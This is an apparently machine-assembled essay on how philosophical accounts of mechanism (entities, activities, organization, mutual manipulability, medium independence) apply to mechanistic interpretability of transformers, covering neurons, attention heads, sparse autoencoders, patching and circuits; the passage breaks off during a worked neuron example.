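# Entities, activities and organization in neural networks: what counts as a part of a mechanism, and what counts as something a part does

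## What happens inside a transformer, and what is a mechanistic explanation of it?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by identifying its parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement lets them do it together. A physiologist explaining blood circulation this way describes a heart that pumps, valves that open and shut, and vessels that connect them in a loop. Philosophers of science call the parts, such as the heart, "entities" and what the parts do, such as pumping, "activities".

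Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain neural networks in a similar style. A neural network computes its output from its input using many stored numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers, so the people who build a network don't automatically know how it works. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to find out by reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and then test the hypothesis. A bad choice of components undermines both the hypotheses and the tests. Researchers have proposed neurons, attention heads, features and circuits, among other things, and it is far from obvious which of these are parts in the philosophers' sense, which are things that parts do, and which, if any, are neither.

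### One prompt, from text to next word

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. Given a stretch of text, a transformer computes a score for every possible next piece of text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Any standard transformer processes a prompt like this in the same stages.

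First, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. If each word and the colon count as one token, this prompt has ten. A table learned in training holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the model's vocabulary. Looking up the ten tokens gives ten vectors, one for each position in the text.

From here on, each position keeps its own running vector, which every layer of the network adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It can be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early paper that much later work builds on. The paper describes layers as "reading" from the stream, which means multiplying the vector by a matrix of stored numbers, and "writing" to it, which means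 adding a result back in.

A layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If xₗ is the residual stream as it enters layer *l*, the stream that leaves the layer is

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + attention output + MLP output

This hides one detail. Real models usually apply the two blocks in turn, so that the MLP reads a stream to which attention has already added something:

yₗ = xₗ + Attn(xₗ)

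xₗ₊₁ = yₗ + MLP(yₗ)

(Both versions omit layer normalization, a rescaling step before each read.) GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 such layers. Unrolling the formula through all of them shows that the final vector equals the original token vector plus every block's addition. A researcher can therefore ask how much each addition raised the score of "Austin". The additions aren't independent, though. What the twentieth MLP adds, for example, depends on its input, which includes what all the earlier blocks added.

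An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much information to draw from that position and from each earlier one, then transforms that information and adds it to the current position's stream. Attention is the only way information from earlier words, such as "Dallas", can reach the final word "is", where the model produces its answer.

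The MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time. Its units are neurons. Each neuron has input weights, which determine what it responds to, and an output vector, which is what it adds to the stream when it does respond. Write rᵢ for the input weights of neuron *i*, cᵢ for a stored constant, and wᵢ for the output vector. The neuron's activation is

aᵢ = σ(rᵢ · y + cᵢ)

where the dot product gets larger the better the stream matches the input weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The whole layer then comes to

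MLP(y) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + b

with b another stored constant. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the usual matrix form, W₂σ(W₁y + b₁) + b₂, and the sum is the same thing written out one column of W₂ at a time. It makes plain how little freedom a single neuron has. Whatever the prompt, neuron *i* can only add more or less of the one vector wᵢ. Some newer models, Llama 3 among them, compute the activation as a product of two readings of the stream, but the output is still a sum of activations times fixed vectors.

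After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Here "Austin" has the highest probability. To write more text, the model appends the chosen token to the input and runs again.

The description so far involves two kinds of number, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion later. Weights are the numbers that training fixes: the token table, the matrices in each head, and every neuron's rᵢ and wᵢ. Activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh for each input: the residual stream, the aᵢ, and the amounts that a head draws from each position (which many papers, unhelpfully, call "attention weights"). If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" in the prompt, every weight stays the same, but activations change and the answer becomes "Sacramento".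 A neuron has a separate activation at each token position, so it has ten in a single run on the ten-token prompt.

### Directions, superposition and dictionaries

Neurons and attention heads are in the architecture, and an engineer decided how many there would be. Researchers have had to add other items, largely because individual neurons turned out to be hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, which is called polysemanticity.

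So researchers began to study directions. An activation vector with *d* numbers can be treated as a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space. On one common hypothesis, the model encodes a single variable, such as how positive a sentence is, along such a line, and the vector's extent along the line gives the variable's value. The line may coincide with one neuron's axis or run at an angle to all of them.

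Superposition is the encoding of more variables than there are dimensions. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular lines as it has dimensions, but a space with many thousands of dimensions can hold far more lines that are nearly perpendicular. A model could use these lines to encode variables, with some interference among them. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large language models.

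If superposition does occur, researchers need a way to disentangle the variables. They can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to do this. The SAE takes an activation vector h from the model under study and computes a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero. It then approximates h as a sum of stored vectors, one for each nonzero entry of z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes large or numerous entries in z, so the SAE learns a large dictionary of vectors but uses only a few at a time.

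Each item in the dictionary is called a dictionary feature. It has a rule for when it is active and a direction that it contributes when active. People or programs label it afterwards ("Texas", say) by inspecting the texts on which it is active. The transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, uses the same kind of dictionary to approximate an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features that spans all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

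The word "feature" on its own is less clearly defined. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that it sometimes refers to something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or the Golden Gate Bridge. Lindsey and colleagues suppose that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of organisms, but concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

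### Switching an item off, or swapping its value

To find out whether an item matters to a behaviour, researchers interfere with it. In ablation, they replace the item's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and let the rest of the computation run. If "Austin" then drops down the list of predictions, the item was contributing to its rank.

Ablation is blunt, because an activation may matter for many reasons at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations at work here carry the information that the text is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Knocking out any of these could damage the answer. Patching is more selective. It replaces an item's value with the value that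 the same item had in another run:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen item with its saved value.
3. Measure how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other item of interest.

Since the two prompts differ only in the landmark, an item that changes the answer has something to do with the landmark. If the other run had used an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would have picked out items that deal with the language of the text.

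The result also depends on which run supplies the value. Suppose the model answers correctly on a clean prompt and fails on a corrupted one. Putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the item is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the item. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give different results. If a component C responds only when A and B are both right, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone does not break it. Real models contain arrangements like this second one. Some have backup heads that take over when a researcher ablates the head that normally performs the task, which makes the normal head look less important than it is.

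Researchers can patch the residual stream at a given layer and position, the output of a whole MLP, a head, a neuron or a dictionary feature. With a refinement called path patching, they can change only what one component passes to another. A successful patch shows that a value makes a difference to the output, but not whether the patched item is a part, a state of a part, or a connection between two parts.

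### Circuits and mechanisms

Researchers usually present the result of such work as a circuit, a subgraph of the model's computation proposed as the mechanism of some behaviour. Its nodes are the items that matter to the behaviour, and its edges are the influences of one item on another. A circuit seldom accounts for all the variation in the behaviour. Barez and colleagues put the typical share at 60 to 80 per cent.

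For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph whose nodes were features from their transcoder, sorted by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The main path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin". A shortcut that bypasses "Texas" operates alongside it. Because the transcoder only approximates the model, they checked the graph by intervening on the model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features found with the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step involving the state. However, the example was selected from the method's successes, and the method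 gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Whether a circuit like this is a mechanism in the philosophers' sense depends on the definition. Definitions have multiplied since the 1990s, and philosophers disagree about how much to require of parts and activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports a broadly accepted minimal definition. Under this definition, a mechanism has parts, also called entities, that act and interact, and it is responsible for some phenomenon because of how this activity is organized. The mechanism doesn't have to work regularly, serve a purpose, or have cleanly separable parts.

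A mechanistic explanation does require a phenomenon, because every mechanism is a mechanism *of* something. Philosophers sometimes call this rule Glennan's Law, after Stuart Glennan, one of the first to define mechanisms in the current debate. What belongs to a mechanism depends on what is relevant to the phenomenon, so nobody can list the parts before saying what they are to explain. In the Dallas case, the phenomenon might be that the model says "Austin" after this one prompt, that it can name the capital of any state, or that it answers in English at all. Each choice changes what counts as part of the mechanism. In patching, researchers make this choice when they pick the second prompt, which determines the difference in behaviour they are studying. Heimersheim and Nanda note that comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find items that distinguish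 Merkel from Biden but miss whatever handles political leaders in general.

Williams and colleagues think that mechanistic interpretability seeks mechanistic explanations in this philosophical sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field in similar terms, as the study of explanations that are, among other things, "causal-mechanistic" and "ontic", meaning that they consist of real, physical entities. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still shares no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The difficulty shows in the definition by Barez and colleagues, who take a mechanism to be the organization of activations, of representational units, *or* of the transformations that the model applies to them. Like the minimal definition, theirs includes organization and a behaviour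 to explain, but it lists transformations, which are things that happen, alongside activations, which are values that something has, without saying which are the parts.

The term "circuit" is used just as loosely. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, first describe a circuit as features linked by weights, then formally define it as a graph whose nodes are neurons. Barez and colleagues allow a node to be an entire attention block, an entire MLP or a single feature. In their discussion of evaluation, "model components" include heads, neurons, whole circuits and even the connections between components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, returned to the Dallas question using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with plain neurons as nodes. Their method traced 257 neurons, and the 23 they picked out by hand fell into six groups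 that match the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found with features. They also count one neuron at two token positions as two nodes. This is sensible for a graph of a computation, but it would be a strange way to count parts, like counting a heart once for each beat.

Grammar doesn't help much either in deciding which items in a transformer are entities, which are activities, and which are neither. "Attention head" is a noun, yet Elhage and colleagues characterize heads by what they do, which is move information from one position to another. The residual stream also sounds like a thing, but they hold that it does no processing itself, which would make it a part without an activity. A direction seems more like a way a thing can vary than a thing itself, and a dictionary feature belongs first to a second network that the researchers built.

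## What do the main accounts of mechanism require of parts and activities?

Philosophers of science have been proposing criteria for sorting such items since the 1990s. Most of their examples come from cell biology and neuroscience, where it is usually clear that there are parts and that the parts do things. They disagree about what makes something a part and what makes something an activity.

### What a sodium channel does

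*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes from a set-up condition to a finishing condition. Its worked example is the voltage-sensitive sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When the cell fires, positively charged sodium ions enter through the channels, and the voltage rises to a peak of about 50 millivolts positive.

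One stretch of the protein, the voltage gate, is shaped like a corkscrew and carries evenly spaced positive charges. Another stretch is a hairpin turn that will line the pore. The ions get in as follows:

1. Positive charge spreading along the cell repels the positive charges on the corkscrew.
2. The corkscrew rotates about its axis and opens a pore through the membrane.
3. The protein bends, which moves the hairpins into the pore. Their pattern of charges makes the pore selective for sodium.
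4. Sodium ions move through the pore into the cell.

The entities include the ions, the membrane, the corkscrew and the hairpins. The activities are repelling, rotating, opening, bending and moving. Activities are what produces change, and they are usually named with verbs. Entities can engage in them only because they have suitable properties. The corkscrew, for example, would not move if it had no charges.

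Machamer and colleagues count activities as a second basic category, alongside entities. They call their opponents substantivalists, people who think things and properties are enough to describe a mechanism such as the sodium channel, which is closed at one moment and open at the next. Substantivalists often speak of an entity's capacities, but Machamer and colleagues argue that we must know that aspirin relieves headaches before we can credit it with the capacity to relieve them. They also object that a sequence of states leaves out how each state led to the next. "Closed, then open" is true of the sodium channel, but it omits the repelling and rotating that a physiologist wants to know about.

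The aspirin argument concerns how people find out about capacities, so a substantivalist can accept all of it and still insist that only things and their properties exist. The objection about missing steps is stronger because it applies to the explanation itself.

Process ontologists make the opposite reduction, treating activities or processes as fundamental and things as derived from them. This view has modern defenders, who are discussed in a later section. "Thinking about Mechanisms" replies that neurobiology and molecular biology contain no known activity that isn't the activity of some entity. This observation about two sciences extends to a third only if the third turns out to be similar.

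If activities are real items, there must be ways to tell them apart. They can differ in their location in space and time, their rate, their duration, and the types of entity and property involved. Finer differences include whether an activity needs contact or works at a distance, which direction it acts in, how much energy it takes and how far its influence reaches. By these standards, the repelling in step 1 and the rotating in step 2 are different activities, even though one immediately follows the other and the same corkscrew takes part in both.

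### Missing arrows, and where explanation stops

Suppose a scientist draws a mechanism as A → B → C. For Machamer and colleagues, each arrow stands for an activity, and a complete description specifies all of them. They call this productive continuity. If the scientist knows that B reliably follows A but can't say what A does to bring B about, an arrow is missing and the explanation has a gap.

This is also why they avoid the words "input" and "output". The shape of the corkscrew and the position of the channel in the membrane affect what happens next, but nothing feeds them in, so they aren't inputs. The process ends with more sodium inside the cell, so "output" is misleading too. A description of only what goes in and what comes out omits most of what they count as the mechanism, including its organization, which covers the position and orientation of the entities and the order, speed and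 duration of their activities.

Filling in arrows could go on forever. Between repelling and rotating one could insert the physics of electric charge, and beneath that, quantum mechanics. In practice each field stops somewhere, at components that it accepts as unproblematic for its purposes. This is bottoming out. In molecular biology and molecular neurobiology, Machamer, Darden and Craver find four kinds of activity at the bottom:

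- geometrico-mechanical activities, such as fitting, turning, colliding and pushing
- electro-chemical activities, such as attracting, repelling and forming chemical bonds
- energetic activities, which come from thermodynamics, such as the diffusion of a substance from where there is more of it to where there is less
- electro-magnetic activities, such as the conduction of electrical impulses along a nerve

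"Thinking about Mechanisms" lists four kinds of activity at which explanations in molecular biology and neurobiology bottom out, or stop: geometrico-mechanical, electro-chemical, energetic and electromagnetic. The sodium channel involves at least the first three. Where a field bottoms out depends on its interests and can change. Seventeenth-century mechanical philosophers allowed only the geometrico-mechanical kind, and the others were added as chemists and students of electricity discovered new ways for things to act. Nothing on the list resembles multiplying a vector by a matrix, but the paper describes the list as likely to grow.

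Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything informative to say about what the four kinds have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stathis Psillos objected in 2004 that defenders of activities never say anything deeper about what activities are. Jim Bogen, one of those defenders, replies that there is nothing deeper to say. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall 2016) quotes his view that "there is no informative general characterization" that separates productive activities from other goings-on. Scientists discover pushing, bonding and diffusing one by one. Machamer, Darden and Craver had already made a similar point about the word "cause", which they think means little until it is replaced with a more specific verb, such as "scrape" or "burn".

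Franklin-Hall thinks this reply concedes too much, and she illustrates why with an example. Some neurons release neurotransmitter, a signalling chemical, when neurotransmitter from another cell binds to receptors in their membrane. Suppose that binding also always makes the nearby membrane vibrate slightly, and that the vibration has no further effects. Someone could then "explain" the release by a chain from binding to vibration to release. Each stage reliably follows the one before, but the explanation is wrong. A defender of activities will say that vibrating doesn't produce the release, but on Bogen's view they can add only that competent scientists don't recognize any such productive activity. The criteria for telling activities apart don't help, because they determine whether two activities differ, not whether something is an activity in the first place.

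### How independent must a part be?

*Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation* (Glennan, 1996) starts from parts and defines a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour because its parts interact according to direct causal laws. Glennan wanted to explain causation itself, and proposed that two events are cause and effect when a mechanism connects them. On this account, every law outside fundamental physics is explained by a mechanism whose parts obey further laws, and so on down to fundamental physics.

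Glennan's theory relies heavily on parts, so he required them to have "robustness and reality" apart from their place in the mechanism. At least in principle, someone should be able to remove a part and study its properties in another setting. A heart valve meets this standard because an engineer can mount it in an artificial pump and see how it opens and shuts. An arbitrary region of the blood, defined only by its location at a given moment, does not meet the standard.

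The removal test is hard to apply to parts that don't last. Some biochemical mechanisms depend on items that exist only briefly, under conditions the mechanism itself provides, and these items can do essential work even if they couldn't survive being moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the test as perhaps too strong for such cases and for the mechanisms of natural selection, though it also cites work by Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson for the opposing view. Even if someone managed to remove such a part, it may lose the properties that matter, because those can depend on its surroundings.

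The laws were also a problem because, as Machamer and colleagues pointed out, biology has few of the required sort and none, for instance, that describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. *Rethinking mechanistic explanation* (Glennan 2002) uses "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations" instead of laws. Such a generalization relates a change in a property of one part to the change it brings about in a property of another. It must still hold when someone deliberately makes the first change, but it doesn't have to hold everywhere. For example, that a receptor opens when neurotransmitter binds to it is a good generalization even though strong acid would destroy the receptor.

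*What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002) bases its account on generalizations like these and adds a condition called modularity. It must be possible in principle to change how one part behaves without changing how the others behave. This is a weaker requirement than the removal test, because the part can stay in place. For example, a car's brakes can be adjusted without being taken out, and the steering still responds to the wheel as before. Modularity does exclude a division into parts where one part can't be changed without changing the rules that govern the rest. The minimal definition doesn't require modularity.

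That minimal definition comes from Glennan's 2017 book. It mentions neither laws nor removal, but its terms are still fairly demanding, as passages quoted in Psillos and Ioannidis's *Mechanisms, Then and Now* show. Glennan holds that entities and activities can't exist without each other, and that mechanisms are particular things whose parts act in particular regions of space and time. An activity, for Glennan, is something an entity does, "and not merely something that happens to an entity". Over twenty years, Glennan had thus come to agree with Machamer, Darden and Craver on most points. One difference is that Glennan takes activities to manifest the powers of entities, whereas they had warned against explaining what things do by their capacities to do it.

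### Finding parts and operations separately

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, are more interested in how scientists arrive at a mechanism. They define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its component parts, its component operations and their organization. They prefer "operation" to "activity" because it draws attention to what is operated on. An enzyme, for example, operates on a substrate, the chemical it changes.

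An operation typically involves an active part, which starts it or keeps it going, and a passive part, which it changes. The change may be in location, in some other property, or in kind, as when a reaction turns one compound into another. When the heart contracts, its chambers are active and the blood is passive, but the blood is still a part of the circulatory system. Bechtel and Abrahamsen count an item that is only moved or altered as a part, provided that something else acts on it, whereas Glennan's remark about doing and happening might exclude such an item if read as a test for parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that in information-processing systems, representations are comparable to the substrate and product of a reaction, while operations move or alter the representations.

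Scientists can decompose a mechanism in two ways. In structural decomposition they look for its component parts, and in functional decomposition they start from the behaviour of the whole and work out which simpler operations would together produce it. Researchers in different fields often do the two jobs. Biochemists can divide the breakdown of sugar in a cell into a series of reactions, each with its substrate and product, without yet knowing which enzyme drives each one. Microscopists, by contrast, identified a part before its function was known when they studied mitochondria, the structures in which cells extract most of their energy from food. They discovered the folds of the inner membrane several years before anyone recognized what the folds were for.

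Carl Craver observes that one can structurally decompose any system by dicing it into cubes, but the cubes will not do anything that helps to explain its behaviour. Bechtel and Abrahamsen therefore follow Craver in looking for *working* parts, the ones that perform the operations in the functional decomposition. They use the term "localization" for matching an operation to a part. In mitochondria, for example, researchers eventually localized one group of reactions in the fluid interior and another in the folds.

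A match between a part and an activity is evidence for both. The existence of the Golgi apparatus had been in doubt since its discovery in the nineteenth century, because microscopists could see it only in stained cells. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it was an artifact, and showed that they could make structures that looked just like it from materials much like the stains. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi region, where they are concentrated and packed into small sacs for secretion. This discovery of what the apparatus does convinced serious investigators that it existed.

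The argument works because the two lines of evidence could have disagreed. They aren't always so independent, because when parts and operations don't match at first, Bechtel and Abrahamsen expect researchers to keep revising both decompositions until they match. That is sensible practice, but a match is weaker evidence the more revision it needed.

They differ from Machamer, Darden and Craver in what they emphasize about organization. A definition that runs from set-up to finish suggests that mechanisms work in a straight sequence, and many do not. When cells break down sugar, a compound called acetyl-CoA forms near the end of the sequence. If too much of it accumulates, it inhibits an enzyme that works earlier on, and so slows its own production. Following the steps in order would miss this feedback. All the accounts require that the arrangement of the parts matter. A heart's pumping depends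 on how its parts are arranged, whereas its weight is the sum of their weights in any arrangement.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen also insist that a model of a mechanism provides the explanation, not the mechanism itself, which operates whether or not anyone understands it. The model may consist of words, equations or, most often in biology, a diagram, and it can be wrong. On this view, the circuits that interpretability researchers draw are models. A node in the drawing may represent a part or an operation, or the researcher may have included it only for convenience.

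### The vibrating membrane and the quarter-neuron

The vibrating membrane shows the problem with relying on activities alone. Vibrating is something the membrane really does, and it may even qualify as an activity, but it has no place in the mechanism for releasing neurotransmitter. This is close to an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Woodward, that activity-based accounts don't explain how being a cause relates to being relevant to an explanation.

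Craver's later work offers an answer, called mutual manipulability. A part is a component of the mechanism for some behaviour if intervening on the part can change the behaviour, and intervening on the behaviour can change what the part does. In practice, one intervenes on the behaviour by supplying whatever triggers it. Stimulating the neuron makes the membrane vibrate, but holding the membrane still would not change neurotransmitter release, so the vibration does not count as a component of the mechanism for that release. The account takes its idea of a cause from Woodward, for whom causal relations are those that one could use to control something. Ablation and patching follow the same logic as mutual manipulability.

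Franklin-Hall accepts that the borrowing may be wise, but denies that it settles where one part stops and the next begins. A model could divide a neuron into four large chunks, ordered from the end that receives signals to the end that sends them. Neurotransmitter arrives and changes the state of the first chunk, each chunk changes the next, and the fourth releases more neurotransmitter. Every claim in this model is true, the relations in it are causal, and the parts are organized. It is still a terrible explanation compared with the textbook one, which includes receptors, ion channels and sacs of neurotransmitter.

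Which rule excludes the quarter-neurons? Craver lists four requirements on good parts, and Franklin-Hall tries them all.

Detection by several independent devices doesn't show where to draw a part's boundaries, because instruments detect properties, such as the material's density at each point. Ordinary laboratory devices can measure the properties of a quarter-neuron too.

*Manipulability.* An experimenter can interfere with one quarter and thereby change the next.

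*Physiological plausibility.* The part must exist in normal conditions, and not just in a contrived experiment. Quarter-neurons exist in every healthy neuron.

Stability is the most promising requirement, because good parts do seem to keep their properties as conditions vary. But requiring only some stability would admit quarter-neurons, while accepting only the most stable parts would leave just the particles of physics. Biologists would then have to give up proteins, which fall apart outside a narrow range of acidity. A compromise is to require that a part's relevant properties last at least as long as the behaviour they help to explain. Quarter-neurons would generally meet this requirement too, because their relevant property is that they pass the signal on, and they will generally do that wherever the neuron as a whole works.

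As in the earlier case, mutual manipulability fails to rule out a quarter of a neuron as a part, because damaging any quarter changes the neuron's behaviour and stimulating the neuron changes every quarter.

One remaining reply is to defer to scientists, whose judgement about parts is usually good. Machamer and colleagues come close to this view when they let the scientists in each field decide where explanations bottom out. Franklin-Hall compares it to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species, which may be accurate but doesn't explain what a species is. Deferring to scientists helps even less in a field like mechanistic interpretability, where researchers haven't yet agreed on what the parts are.

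Localization gives a better defence. A biochemist's list of operations for the neuron includes binding neurotransmitter, opening channels and admitting calcium. These operations don't match up with quarters of the neuron, because channels open in all four quarters and a single quarter may do several different jobs. Someone could get a perfect match by adding "carry the signal a quarter of the way" to the list, but only by inventing the operation to suit the part. The defence therefore works to the extent that the operations are identified independently of the parts, which can be checked case by case. Franklin-Hall concludes only that the mechanists' account is incomplete, and nothing in the argument shows it to be false.

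### Is a causal pathway enough?

Several philosophers have tried to state what the competing definitions of mechanism share. Illari and Williamson's 2012 definition is almost the same as Glennan's minimal definition, and both are meant to fit every science in which researchers talk about mechanisms, from physics to the social sciences. Both use the phrase "responsible for", which is deliberately loose. A virus is responsible for a disease in the sense that it starts the process that leads to the disease, while the opening of channels is responsible for a neuron's firing in the sense that it is what happens inside the neuron as it fires.

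Marie Kaiser and Beate Krickel argued in 2017 that the phenomena to be explained are also generally objects engaged in an occurring, which may be a process, an event or a state. For example, the phenomenon is a cell contracting or an ion channel activating, not the cell by itself or contraction in the abstract. By this standard, "factual recall" is an incomplete description of a phenomenon, and a complete one would be "Claude 3.5 Haiku completing the Dallas prompt with 'Austin'". The phenomenon then has the same form as the parts and activities that explain it, so a part acting in one explanation can be the phenomenon in another, which is where talk of levels comes from.

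Psillos and Ioannidis think that even the minimal definitions involve too much philosophy, because they still raise the questions of how entities differ from activities, how activities relate to interactions, and what organization is. Scientists can describe mechanisms without answering these questions. When cell biologists and pathologists call apoptosis, a form of cell death, a mechanism, they mean only a causal pathway that leads to the death of the cell. So Psillos and Ioannidis propose a "truly minimal" account, on which a mechanism is just a causal pathway described in the language of some theory.

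Psillos and Ioannidis take Newton as their precedent. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected that Newton's theory of gravity gave no mechanism, by which they meant bits of matter pushing on other bits. Newton answered that it was enough for gravity to exist, to follow the stated law and to account for the motions of the planets and the sea. A causal explanation could be perfectly good without meeting the mechanical philosophers' idea of what causes must be like. Psillos and Ioannidis say it can also be good without meeting today's mechanists' requirements about entities and activities.

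Glennan regards the metaphysical questions as unavoidable. Psillos and Ioannidis accept that they are interesting, but deny that anyone must answer them to understand how scientists use the word "mechanism". They are probably right, but someone still has to choose the points along a causal pathway. The chain of quarter-neurons is a causal pathway too. Only the phrase "described in the language of some theory" could exclude it, and that works for neurons because biology already has a theory that includes receptors and channels. In interpretability, people still disagree about which vocabulary to use. Psillos and Ioannidis's proposal does allow for a circuit that gives a correct causal explanation of what a model does although few of its nodes are parts of anything. The other accounts would have trouble describing this outcome.

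### Tests for a part, an activity and organization

The tests below vary in strictness. An item that fails the removal test may still be a component, since the later definition by the test's author doesn't mention removal. Passing the test doesn't prove that an item is a component either, as the quarter-neuron shows. On every account, though, a component must contribute something to the phenomenon.

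| Applies to | Test | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Part | It does something that contributes to the phenomenon, or something else acts on it in a way that contributes | All three accounts require a link to activities; Bechtel and Abrahamsen explicitly include passive parts |
| Part | It has properties of its own that fit it for this role | Machamer and colleagues |
| Part | Researchers can pick it out by one method and its operation by another, and the two match | Bechtel and Abrahamsen |
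| Part | One could change how it behaves without changing how the other parts behave | Woodward |
| Part | One could in principle remove it and study it elsewhere | Glennan, in 1996 only |
| Part | Intervening on it can change the phenomenon, and setting off the phenomenon can change what it does | Craver |
| Activity | It produces a change, and is more than a difference between two successive states | Machamer and colleagues |
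| Activity | Some entity engages in it | All three accounts |
| Activity | Its location, rate, duration or participants distinguish it from other activities | Machamer and colleagues |
| Organization | The components produce the phenomenon because of how they are arranged, and not as a mere sum | All three accounts |
| Organization | Every step from set-up to finish has a known activity behind it | Machamer and colleagues |

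## Can a mechanism have parts that are computational rather than physical?

A neuron in a language model is a set of numbers stored in memory until a chip needs them. The circuits that multiply its inputs do the same for thousands of other neurons and for attention heads, so nobody could open the computer and remove a neuron as they could remove a valve from a heart. If the parts of a mechanism must be separate pieces of matter, neurons and attention heads don't qualify, whatever other criteria they meet. Philosophers faced this problem earlier with ordinary computers, and much of their discussion concerns an answer by Gualtiero Piccinini.

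### Computation as the job of a mechanism

Almost anything computes if any labelling of its physical states is allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the problem with a rock that warms in the morning sun from a temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If the first and third temperatures are labelled 0 and the other two 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, like a circuit that keeps inverting its own output.

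Piccinini's remedy is to define a computing system as a mechanism whose purpose is to process vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is either a state that can vary, such as a voltage, or one particular value of that state. A rule maps inputs, and sometimes internal states, to outputs, and the system needn't contain a written copy of it. The rule must depend only on differences between parts of the vehicles along certain dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator's circuits respond to whether a voltage is high or low, not to the colour of the wire.

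The rock doesn't count as computing because inverting isn't its purpose. Defining computation by purpose also allows for mistakes. A calculator that answers 5 to 2 + 2 has miscomputed, whereas on accounts that equate computation with causal structure, it has correctly computed some other function.

Because the rule ignores everything else about the vehicles, Piccinini calls them medium-independent. Medium independence differs from multiple realizability, which means only that different physical set-ups can do the same job. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, repeats Piccinini's example of a mousetrap, which may use a spring, a laser detector that drops a cage, or a hole under a piece of fabric with cheese in the middle. Every version still has to act on a mouse. With a device that takes two numbers X and Y and returns X to the power Y, the things it works on can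 also be made of any material with enough distinguishable states. Medium independence therefore implies multiple realizability, apart from "certain weird cases" that Piccinini mentions in the comments on his blog post *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*. The reverse doesn't hold, since the mousetrap is multiply realizable but not medium-independent.

So a transformer's activations must be replaceable, as well as the chips it runs on. The activations meet this condition. Chips can store them as patterns of high and low voltage, and *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (Garavaglia and Giunti, 2026) mentions that engineers have proposed analog hardware for attention.

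### What a transformer operates on, and where the explanation stops

In the Dallas prompt, the first vehicles are the tokens, which reach the model as whole numbers that index a table. After the lookup, the vehicles are vectors and the individual numbers in them. What a vector is about, such as Texas, is a separate question from what state the model is in. A made-up neuron that reads a stream of three numbers is enough to show the main operations:

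1. The stream is (2, −1, 0.5) and the neuron's input weights are (1, 1, 2). Multiply the matching entries and add the results: 2 − 1 + 1 = 2.
2. Add the stored constant, here −0.5, to get 1.5.
3. Apply the nonlinearity. If it turns negative numbers into zero, it leaves 1.5 alone.
4. Multiply the output vector, (0, 2, −1), by 1.5 and add the result to the stream, which becomes (2, 2, −1).

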